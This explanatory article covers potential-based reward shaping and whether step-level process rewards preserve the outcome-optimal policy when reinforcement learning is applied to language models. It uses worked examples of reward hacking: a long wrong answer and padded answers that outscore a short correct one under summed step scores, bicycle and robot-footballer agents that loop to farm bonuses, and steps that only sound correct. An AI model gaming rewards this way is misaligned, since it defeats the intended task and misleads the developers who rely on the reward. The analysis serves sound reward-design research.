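# When step-level rewards preserve or change the outcome-optimal policy

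## What step rewards are and what it means to keep the optimal policy

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned high rewards. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can often check a final answer. The simplest reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many training schemes add smaller rewards for the intermediate steps of a solution. These step rewards can speed up learning, but they can also change what the model learns to do, since a wrong solution that collects many of them may earn a higher total than a right one.

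Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding one kind of extra reward, potential-based shaping, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This method assigns a number to every situation and rewards each move with roughly the change in that number. People who design step rewards for language models often appeal to this theorem, but whether it applies depends on what counts as a situation, a reward and "unchanged".

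### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for which state comes next, and a reward for each transition. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, treat text generation as an MDP whose state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything the model has generated so far. The action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Appending the token to the prefix gives the next state, with no chance involved. The episode ends when the model emits a special end-of-sequence token, and no reward is earned after that. Han and Hu assume that every answer stops eventually, which developers enforce with a maximum length. *Hista and Numca* (2026) also treats reaching that limit as the end of the episode.

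The action can also be a whole reasoning step, such as a line of algebra. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) does this for grade-school problems, with a line break marking the end of each step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also treats steps as actions, but it trains the model token by token, putting each step's reward on its last token and zero on the others. Without discounting, a solution's total reward is the same whether it is summed over steps or tokens.

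Because the state contains the whole text, exactly one route leads to each state, unlike in a maze, where many routes lead to the same square. Every finished solution therefore has its own final state, even if another solution reaches the same number in different words.

A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. A language model is a policy in this sense, and the probability that it writes a particular solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The return of a solution is the total reward it collects,

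G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a given prompt, the expected return of a policy is the average of G over the solutions it writes, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

The outcome reward R arrives once, at the end. Most work on language models assumes that R is 1 or 0 and that the discount factor γ is 1. The expected return is then the probability of a right answer, and a policy is optimal if it always ends in a right answer (provided that some right answer fits within the length limit). Many policies are usually optimal. One might write two short lines, another two pages, and a third might reach the right number by an invalid argument. A discount factor below 1 changes which policies are optimal, even without step rewards. At γ = 0.9 per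 step, a right answer in two steps has a return of 0.9 and a right answer in four steps has a return of 0.729, so the discount favours shorter answers.

### Why anyone adds step rewards

A step reward, written F, is given for an intermediate step and added to the outcome reward R, so the model trains on R + F. The main reason to add one is that R is sparse. A solution may run to hundreds or thousands of tokens but receive only one number. If a ten-step solution fails because of an arithmetic slip in step seven, training on R makes all ten steps less likely, including the six good ones before the slip. Working out which decisions caused the success or failure is the credit assignment problem, and with R alone the training method can solve it only statistically, over many samples.

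R also has a problem unrelated to speed, which is that it gives the same reward to a sound derivation and a flawed one that happens to reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone with a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. For both, a learned scorer chose among 96 samples. The models had similar final-answer error rates, at 16.6% and 14.8%, but human annotators found reasoning errors in 12.4% of the first model's correctly answered solutions and 4.4% of the second's. The size of this gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters must flag an error and 22.8% if one is enough. Someone who adds step rewards to penalize flawed reasoning wants some of the policies that are optimal under R to stop being optimal.

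Step rewards often come from a process reward model (PRM), a learned model that scores each reasoning step. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, define a PRM as a function that divides a complete solution into consecutive pieces and returns each piece with a score. A model that scores only the whole solution is the trivial case with one piece. Sometimes the prompt instructs the model writing the solution to mark its steps, and sometimes the scorer divides the solution by a rule of thumb, such as starting a new step wherever the next token was especially hard to predict. If the model being trained marks its own steps, it has some control over how many scores it receives.

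Step scores also differ in what they measure. Uesato and colleagues use a process-supervised scorer to estimate whether the steps so far are correct, and an outcome-supervised scorer, also queried after every step, to estimate the chance that the solution will eventually reach the right answer. These estimates can differ because a solution can be correct so far but unlikely to reach the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of the estimated probability that a step is correct. This logarithm is never positive, so adding a step can never raise the total, whereas with raw probabilities adding a step can never lower it. Some recent schemes train no scorer. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) obtains step scores for agents from a general-purpose model that returns probabilities, and adds them to the quantity that drives the training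 update.

### Three answers to one prompt

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that dense reward is not automatically better, since a policy may learn to produce steps that only sound correct. By contrast, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes PRMs that score each step as a direct application of potential-based shaping, and credits them with its guarantee that the optimal policy still maximises final-answer correctness. This is false of PRMs in general, as an example with three invented answers shows.

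Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways. S is correct and has only two steps. P is also correct, but it follows the same two steps with two more that add nothing. W is long and wrong, with several plausible steps before a weaker last one. A PRM scores every step between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum of scores | R | R + sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (short, correct) | 0.8, 0.9 | 1.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
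| P (padded, correct) | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| W (long, wrong) | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Under R alone, S and P tie at 1 and W gets 0, so a policy is optimal if it never writes W, however it divides its probability between S and P. Cheng and colleagues give the standard formula for using scores as step rewards, in which the value of a step is the expected sum of its own score and all later ones, discounted by γ. With γ = 1 and R added at the end, the totals for S, P and W are 2.7, 4.5 and 5.0. The expected return of a policy that mixes the answers is a weighted average of these totals, so the only optimal policy is now to write W, the wrong answer, every time.

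The scorer gave its lowest score, 0.6, to the wrong answer, which is the right place for it if the mistake is in the last step.

### Four things "preserving" can mean

The scores in the table don't preserve the optimal policy under any reasonable definition. Most proposed step rewards are less clear-cut, and authors who claim that theirs preserve the optimal policy don't all mean the same thing.

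Exact invariance means that R and R + F have the same set of optimal policies. *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines policy-invariant shaping by this equality. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the 1999 paper state it as a two-way condition, that every optimal policy under the changed reward is also optimal under the original, "and vice versa". In the example, S and P must stay tied and W must stay below them. Even a harmless-looking F can break this. If F deducts 0.01 for every step, S gets 0.98, P gets 0.96 and W gets −0.06, so only S is optimal, though losing P would matter to few people.

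Weak preservation requires only that every policy optimal under R + F is also optimal under R. Some policies that are optimal under R may no longer be optimal under R + F. The 0.01 deduction meets this condition. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) looks for added rewards that provably meet it.

With these three answers to choose from, weak preservation also holds if the PRM scores are multiplied by 0.5 before being added to the outcome reward, but a perfectly trained model then pads every solution. The totals become 1.85 for S, 2.75 for P and 2.5 for W, so the padded answer P, which is correct, is the only optimum. P stays on top for any weight between 0 and ⅔, and W overtakes it above ⅔. With a right-or-wrong outcome reward, weak preservation protects only accuracy.

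*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) uses a related condition for goal-directed tasks, which allows the optimal policy to change as long as the agent ends up in the region where an agent optimal under the original reward would. In a maze, this condition is weaker than weak preservation, since the agent may take a worse route to the same goal. In text generation, the final state determines the whole route, so the two conditions coincide when the outcome reward is undiscounted.

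With weight 0.5, P has the highest total, but W now beats S, 2.5 to 1.85. A model that rarely writes P would receive more reward by moving from S, the short correct answer, to W, the wrong one. Both conditions so far concern only the optimal policies, but a model in training mostly follows worse ones. A third standard therefore requires F to leave the ranking of all policies unchanged, including bad ones.

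In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish ranking all policies alike from exact invariance. They show that two rewards in a finite MDP rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and redistribution of reward among possible next states that keeps each action's average the same. In text generation, each action leads to a single known next state, so redistribution has no effect and only shaping and rescaling matter.

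Keeping the ranking of policies implies keeping the optimal set, but a reward can keep the optimal set and still change the ranking. Suppose there is a second wrong answer, W′, with R = 0, and F only deducts 1 from W′. The optimal policies are still those that write only S and P. Now suppose one model writes S half the time and W′ half the time, and another writes S 40% of the time and W 60%. Under R, the first has the higher expected return, 0.5 to 0.4. Under R + F, the first has 0 and the second still has 0.4, so the less accurate model ranks higher. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a more general case. Its method for rebuilding a reward for a different discount factor guarantees the same optimal set but not the same ordering.

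If adding F never changes the set of optimal policies, whatever R is, then it never changes the ranking of the other policies either. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove this in *Calculus on MDPs*. If R is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal under R, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone. All policies therefore have the same expected return C under F. Adding F to any other reward adds C to every policy's expected return and leaves their order unchanged. The deduction for W′ preserves the optimal set only because R was already 0 for W′ and 1 for the other answers. If R had been zero for all answers, the same F would have made W′ worse than the rest. A guarantee that relies on a particular R may therefore preserve only the optimal set, not the whole ranking.

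None of this determines where a model will be when training stops, and training always stops short of the optimum. The fourth meaning of "preserve" is that a finite training run gives the same result with and without F. Even potential-based shaping does not guarantee that. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) covers learners that store a Q-value, an estimated return, for each action in each state. It shows that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts from Q-values based on the potential. Learners with different starting Q-values can approach the same optimum but behave quite differently after a thousand updates, and shaping is used to produce that difference.

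Step rewards can push training just as strongly in the wrong direction. GRPO, a widely used training method for reasoning models, samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes for each the advantage (r − mean)/(standard deviation), where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the group is S, P and W, training on R gives advantages of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Adding the summed scores to R changes these to −1.38, 0.44 and 0.94. The first update then makes the short correct answer, S, less likely and the wrong answer, W, more likely, long before training could reach an optimal policy.

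Adding the same constant to all three rewards would not change these advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. This invariance depends on the training method. Han and Hu consider the common case where the model that generates the samples differs slightly from the model being trained, so developers reweight the samples and cap the weights to keep them from growing too large. Adding a constant to every reward then changes the expected update of a plain policy-gradient method that doesn't centre the rewards, even though the constant cannot change the ranking of any two policies here.

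## Reward loops and the potential-based theorem, 1998–1999

The 1999 theorem explains a failure that Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had already reported in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they gave it a bonus for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it" (quoted in Klassen). The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

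The agent had learned the behaviour that the reward favoured. Suppose the bonus is proportional to the ground gained toward a distant goal, with no penalty for moving away. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle 40 metres closer to the goal and then takes it 40 metres further away, so the agent earns the bonus for 40 metres of progress. It can repeat this for as long as the episode lasts, whereas it can reach the goal only once.

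Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a robot footballer that gets a bonus for getting the ball. It "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. In Parr's version of the bicycle story, the bonus is for balancing, and the agent circles because turning towards the goal is risky. In both versions, the agent can return to an earlier situation with more reward than it had before. Parr notes that a designer could try to fix this by making the bonus small enough, but that the right size is hard to find in practice.

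### A loop with numbers

Klassen reduces the bicycle to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move between neighbouring positions has a reward of −1, the move from position 4 to the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage the agent to move right, a designer might add 3 to the reward for every rightward move between positions. Alternatively, the designer might assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal, then add the change in potential to the reward for each move.

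| Move | No bonus | +3 for moving right | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position right | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One position left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Right, then back left | −2 | 1 | −2 |

With the plain bonus, riding straight from position 1 to the goal earns 106, and each extra trip right and back adds 1. There is no best policy, since another trip always increases the total.

With potentials, moving right still gives a reward of 2, but moving left now subtracts the bonus of 3. A loop therefore adds no net bonus and lowers the return by 2, as in the original task. The return rises from 97 to 106 for the direct ride and from 95 to 104 for a ride with one extra loop. Both increase by 9, the difference in potential between the goal and position 1.

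Parr presents this as the intuition for the theorem in the undiscounted case, where the bonuses around every loop should sum to zero. If the agent can always return to its starting state, this condition implies that the bonus comes from a potential. Any two routes from a starting state to some state s can be made into loops by adding the same return path to each. Both loops sum to zero, so both routes collect the same total bonus. That total can serve as Φ(s), and the bonus for any single move is then the potential where the move ends minus the potential where it starts.

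### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell consider an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and write the reward for each transition as R(s, a, s′). If γ = 1, they also require an absorbing state, one that the agent can never leave and that pays nothing, and every policy must reach it with probability 1. A designer adds a bonus F(s, a, s′) to R and leaves the states, actions, transitions and discount factor alone. The bonus is potential-based if some function Φ of the state alone satisfies

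F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every possible move, except that with γ = 1 the formula need not cover moves out of the absorbing state. The discount factor in this formula is the one the agent uses.

The theorem has two halves:

- **Sufficiency:** if F is potential-based, the original and the shaped MDP have the same optimal policies, whatever the transitions and the reward R.
- **Necessity:** if F is not potential-based, there are transitions and a reward R for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it.

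According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, in 1975 Porteus established a result similar to the first half of the theorem, under the name "transformation method", and the 1999 paper added a partial converse.

Sufficiency does not depend on Φ being sensible. Random potentials would also preserve the optimal policies, though they might make learning slower.

### Why the bonus cannot matter: adding up the return

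Consider one run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})].

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on down the line. MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) describes this as a payment on entering a state that the next step takes back. Only the two ends survive:

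γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, because the potentials of finitely many states are bounded. If γ = 1, the run ends in the absorbing state, whose potential is 0 in the proof. (In Klassen's example the goal has potential 9, but subtracting 9 from all five potentials leaves every undiscounted bonus the same.) In both cases the bonuses sum to −Φ(s₀), which no action can change because the run starts in s₀.

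Write Vπ(s) for the expected return of a policy π that starts in state s. Every run from s loses the same amount, so averaging over runs gives

V′π(s) = Vπ(s) − Φ(s),

where the prime marks the shaped MDP. This holds for every policy, good or bad. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and a policy that falls 0.05 short of the optimum still falls exactly 0.05 short.

With discounting, the shaping bonuses around a loop need not sum to zero. Suppose positions 1 and 2 still have potentials 0 and 3, but γ = 0.9. An agent that starts in position 2, moves left and comes back receives −3 for the first move and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the second, which is worth 2.43 after discounting. The loop has a net bonus of −0.57, so shaping seems to penalise it. But if the agent repeats the loop for ever, the bonuses sum to −0.57 / (1 − 0.81) = −3, which is −Φ for position 2. Every other endless run from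 position 2 gets the same −3. A discounted loop can have a positive or negative bonus, but the bonuses over the rest of an endless run bring the total to −Φ for the starting position.

Text generation with a length limit meets the theorem's conditions at γ = 1, because there are finitely many possible texts and every answer ends. The three sample answers show what changes when the same PRM scores are used as potentials instead of rewards. Here, the potential of a prefix is the score of its latest step, the prompt has potential 0.5, and every finished solution has potential 0.

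| Answer | Bonus at each step | Sum of bonuses | R | R + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (short, correct) | 0.3, −0.8 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| P (padded, correct) | 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.9 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| W (long, wrong) | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

S and P tie again, and W is 1 behind them, as it was under the outcome reward. The padding in P adds no reward because its steps leave the potential at 0.9. The last score of each answer, including the 0.6 for W's weak final step, no longer affects the total, because a finished solution has potential 0 regardless of its score.

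### The same result from action values

A learner usually chooses between actions by comparing their Q-values instead of adding up rewards over whole runs. The standard proof, which Klassen and Parr both present, works directly with Q-values.

Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

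Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)],

where the average E is over next states s′ and the maximum is over next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and subtract it again. Since Φ(s′) does not depend on a′, it can move inside the maximum:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The two middle terms are the bonus F. If Q̂ stands for Q\* − Φ, the line becomes

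Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)],

which is the Bellman equation of the shaped MDP.

This equation has only one solution. When γ is below 1, if two functions both solved it, their largest difference could be at most γ times itself, so it would have to be zero. When γ = 1, the requirement that every policy reaches the absorbing state guarantees uniqueness. So Q̂ is the optimal action value of the shaped MDP:

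Q′\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s).

An optimal policy picks an action with the highest value in each state. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so their ranking does not change. If two actions are worth 0.7 and 0.4 and the potential is 0.5, their shaped values are 0.2 and −0.1, and the gap is still 0.3. Both proofs fail if the potential depends on the action, because the amount subtracted would then differ between actions in the same state.

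### What necessity means

By the second half of the theorem, any F that is not potential-based leads to a suboptimal policy for some choice of transitions and reward R. Those transitions and R are chosen after F is fixed, so F may still preserve the optimal policy in the designer's own task. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, other transformations "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

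The construction needs only three states. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give a version modelled on the 1999 proof. Their theorem covers games with several players, and an MDP is the one-player case. Suppose F depends only on the two states of a move. Pick an end state e, where no more bonuses arrive, and try the potential Φ(s) = −F(s, e). This choice reproduces the bonus for every move into e. But F is not potential-based, so the formula must fail for some other move, from s₁ to s₂, say, where the two are different states. The size of the failure is

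Δ = F(s₁, s₂) − [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, e) − F(s₁, e).

Δ is the extra bonus for going from s₁ to e by way of s₂ instead of directly. Suppose s₁ offers exactly those two routes, the direct move has a real reward of Δ/2, and all other real rewards are zero. Without the bonus, the direct route is worth Δ/2 and the detour 0. With it, the direct route is worth F(s₁, e) + Δ/2 and the detour F(s₁, e) + Δ. The bonus therefore changes the better route from direct to detour if Δ is positive, and from detour to direct if Δ is negative.

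With γ = 1 and a bonus of 0.2 for every step, the two-step detour earns Δ = 0.2 more in bonuses than the one-step direct route. If the direct move has a real reward of 0.1 and the detour has none, the totals are 0.3 for the direct route and 0.4 for the detour, so the agent takes the worse route. If the direct move had a real reward of 1, the totals would be 1.2 and 0.4, and the agent would take the direct route. The bonus reverses the choice only when the direct route's real advantage is between 0 and 0.2.

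A bonus that depends on the action is even easier to exploit. Suppose actions a and b lead to the same state, and b has a real reward of 0.1 while a has none. If F is 0.2 higher for a than for b, the agent will choose a even though it should choose b.

In these tasks, none of the original optimal policies remains optimal once the bonus is added, so even weak preservation fails. A designer who wants a guarantee for every possible task therefore gains nothing by asking only for weak preservation. Rescaling the reward does not contradict this result. Doubling R never changes the best policy, but it is the same as adding F = R, a bonus that changes whenever R does, while the theorem concerns a single F that must work for every R.

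A designer who knows the transitions and reward in advance may be able to make more harmless changes, as the study notes *Inverse RL* remark. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out every change that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. Some of these depend on the transitions. For example, a designer can change the reward for a transition by any amount if that transition is impossible in the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly describes the potential form as the standard restriction that needs no assumption about the transitions. The three-state construction also relies on two routes that meet in the same state. Different routes never meet in text, so the necessity result is much weaker there.

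### Choosing the potential

The theorem allows any potential, so the choice of potential affects only how fast the agent learns. Ng, Harada and Russell suggest choosing Φ close to the optimal value function V\*, where V\*(s) is the highest expected return any policy can get from state s. If Φ equals V\*, the optimal value of every state in the shaped MDP is V\*(s) − V\*(s) = 0. Parr points out that value iteration, which improves an initial guess of the values in repeated passes, then finishes after one pass if the guess is zero.

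It also removes the need to plan ahead. In the Bellman equation, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and what follows is now worth zero under optimal play. As Lu and colleagues show, this leaves

Q′\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)].

The best action is the one with the highest expected immediate reward.

In Klassen's row of positions, the original task has optimal values of 97, 98, 99 and 100 for positions 1 to 4, and 0 at the goal. If these values are used as potentials, the shaped reward for moving right from position 1 is −1 + 98 − 97 = 0. The reward for moving left from position 2 is −1 + 97 − 98 = −2, and the reward for the final move to the goal is 100 + 0 − 100 = 0. Every move toward the goal gives 0 and every move away from it gives −2, so an agent that looks only one move ahead will go straight to the goal.

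Computing V\* requires solving the task, which would make shaping unnecessary, so the practical advice is to use an estimate of V\* as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell did this for a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They reasoned that a move toward the goal gains about 0.8 squares on average, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square 8 moves from the goal has a potential of −10.

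In a second grid the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was minus an estimate of the remaining steps, t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is a rough number of steps for the whole trip and n is how many of the five subgoals (the four flags and the goal) the agent has reached. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is halfway to the next subgoal. Of the 1999 examples, this one most resembles a step reward for reasoning. The potential rises by t/5 at each subgoal, and the agent can't collect that rise twice because n never goes down.

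A bad guess can slow learning and lead the agent to explore in the wrong places. Parr thinks the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same.

Setting Φ = V\* would help little when training a language model on right and wrong answers. With no discounting, V\* is 1 for every unfinished prefix from which a right answer still fits within the length limit. That includes most prefixes that contain a mistake, because an optimal policy could correct it. Steps that leave room for a right answer therefore earn a bonus of 0, whether or not they are sound. A right final answer then gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a wrong one usually gets 0 − 1 = −1 on its last step, so the shaped reward is about as sparse as the outcome reward. A more informative potential has to estimate the current model's chance of success from each prefix. The proofs also cover that choice, provided Φ stays fixed, but the steps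 with the highest immediate reward are then those that most improve the current model's chances, which need not be the steps an optimal policy would take.

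## Discounts, changing potentials and how episodes end, 2003–2017

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential that depends only on the state, a bonus that uses the agent's own discount factor, and runs that either continue forever or end in an absorbing state. Between 2003 and 2017, researchers worked out how a potential affects learning and which of these assumptions a designer can drop. A potential can depend on the action or change during training if the learner accounts for this correctly. The assumption about how runs end is harder to drop, and some published rewards for reasoning models violate it.

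### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values has a short proof. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps its Q-values in a table. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and arriving in s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Wiewiora compares two learners with the same experiences. The shaped learner receives the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of r. The head-start learner receives no bonus, but each of its entries for a state s starts higher by Φ(s).

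The claim is that both tables always change by the same amounts. Suppose this has held so far. Each entry of the head-start learner then still equals the shaped learner's entry Q(s, a) plus Φ(s), so the bracket in its next update is

r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The right-hand side is the shaped learner's bracket, bonus included, so both learners' next changes are also equal. For example, suppose γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a move with no real reward goes from a state with potential 0.5 to one with potential 0.8. If the shaped learner starts from zeros, its entry rises from 0 to 0.15, while the head-start learner's entry rises from 0.5 to 0.65.

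The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions based only on the differences between Q-values, because Φ(s) adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action in state s. Wiewiora notes that almost all the usual rules do this, including greedy, ε-greedy and Boltzmann action selection.

So a potential works like an initial guess about the values, which experience gradually overwrites. It changes only the course of learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where an agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the starting Q-values are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values and predictable moves, it grows only polynomially. A badly chosen potential can therefore leave the optimal policy unchanged but make it impractical to learn.

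For small problems, Wiewiora recommends initializing the Q-table with the potential instead of adding the bonus. Developers usually train reasoning models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and need no Q-table, so the equivalence between the bonus and the initial Q-values doesn't carry over as it stands.

### Potentials that depend on the action or change over time

A scorer that rates individual steps is really rating an action taken in a state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended shaping to potentials of this kind, so that a designer can give advice about actions directly. The bonus becomes

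F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the next action the agent takes. The bonuses still cancel along a run, but they now leave −Φ(s, a), so the shaped value of an action is its original value minus its own potential, and this can reverse a ranking.

Suppose two actions are worth 0.7 and 0.4, and a designer who correctly believes that the first is better gives them potentials of 0.6 and 0.1. Their shaped values are the differences, 0.1 and 0.3, so a learner that picks the action with the higher shaped value takes the worse one. To choose correctly, the learner has to add each potential back before comparing the actions, which restores the original values of 0.7 and 0.4. The guarantee therefore holds only if the learner uses this selection rule along with the bonus.

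Potentials can also change during training, for instance because developers keep retraining the scorer. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that this is harmless if

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The cancellation survives because the potential credited on entering a state is the same number as the potential deducted on leaving it. If the agent enters a prefix at 0.8, the scorer changes, and the next step deducts 0.6, the agent keeps a bonus of 0.2 that nothing cancels. Scoring every step of one answer with the same version of the scorer avoids the problem.

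Devlin and Kudenko found that agents can settle on a policy even if their potential never settles, which some researchers had thought impossible. They tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. In one version, every state the agent entered received a fresh random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the state's distance from the goal, so on average it drew the agent away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, agents in both versions still learned the 41-step route, though they took longer than agents without shaping.

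Wiewiora's equivalence fails when the potential changes during learning, because no initial Q-table can account for the later changes. Devlin and Kudenko also tested a game in which two agents must coordinate. Agents without shaping settled on the best joint policy less than 10% of the time, and agents with random shaping did so more often. Both kinds settled only on joint policies that were already stable in the original game, so shaping affected which stable policy they reached but created no new ones.

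Jenner and colleagues note that later work combined action-dependent and time-varying potentials, and they derive both extensions from a single mathematical argument. Time-varying potentials can also convert other bonuses into a form that preserves the optimal policy, as Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) do for exploration bonuses in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*.

### What the discount factor does

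With γ = 1, the bonus is the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). People sometimes also use the plain difference when γ is below 1, which the theorem doesn't cover. The plain difference then equals the correct bonus plus an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) for each state the agent enters, so it rewards the agent for spending time in states with high potential.

Suppose γ = 0.9, one state has potential 1, and all others, including the end, have potential 0. Under the plain difference, the agent gains 1 on entering the state, nothing while it waits there, and −1 on leaving. Waiting delays the deduction, so discounting shrinks it more. An agent that leaves at once gets a net bonus of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and one that waits ten steps gets 1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69. If going straight to the end had a real reward of 0.5, the agent would do better to wait ten steps and earn no real reward.

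The correct form removes this incentive by penalising waiting. The agent receives 0.9 for entering, −0.1 for each step it waits and −1 for leaving, so the discounted total is 0 however long it waits. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows the same contrast by writing the decision problem as a linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints. Everything the agent controls cancels out of the added term with the correct form but not with the plain difference, where the transition probabilities of the particular task determine whether the optimal policy is preserved.

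If potentials are negative, the correct form gives the agent a positive reward for standing still. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with γ = 0.9. A robot in a grid of offices gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and delivering it to an office. Stepping on a decoration breaks it and ends the episode with no reward. A machine with a few states tracks the robot's progress, and its states provide the potentials. The value of a state, assuming the next event happens at once, is 0.9 before the coffee and 1 with it. The paper uses the negatives of these values as potentials and gives every ending a potential of 0. The table compares the resulting rewards with those from the positive values, which are closer to the choice Ng, Harada and Russell recommended.

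| Event | Reward with potentials −0.9 and −1 | Reward with potentials 0.9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wander without coffee | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Pick up the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Wander with coffee | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Break a decoration with coffee | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Deliver the coffee (real reward 1 included) | 2.0 | 0 |

With the negative potentials, breaking a decoration immediately gives a bonus of 0.9, and wandering forever gives 0.09 + 0.081 + …, which also sums to 0.9. Every possible run receives exactly 0.9 in discounted bonuses, and only delivery adds real reward. With the positive potentials, every run loses 0.9 instead. Both columns lead to the same best policy, though a beginner would find the second much easier to read.

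Toro Icarte and colleagues regret the reward for broken decorations but can't remove it by giving bad endings a different potential, because the theorem does not allow that. They found that shaping helped ordinary Q-learning in two grid worlds. In a harder task with continuous positions and several goals at once, shaping made every method they tried perform worse.

Even the correct form can give misleading rewards at individual steps. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with positive potentials and γ below 1, a small improvement earns a negative bonus. At γ = 0.9, a reasoning step that raises the estimated chance of success from 0.80 to 0.88 gets 0.9 × 0.88 − 0.80 = −0.008. The guarantee still holds despite the wrong sign, which cannot occur when γ = 1.

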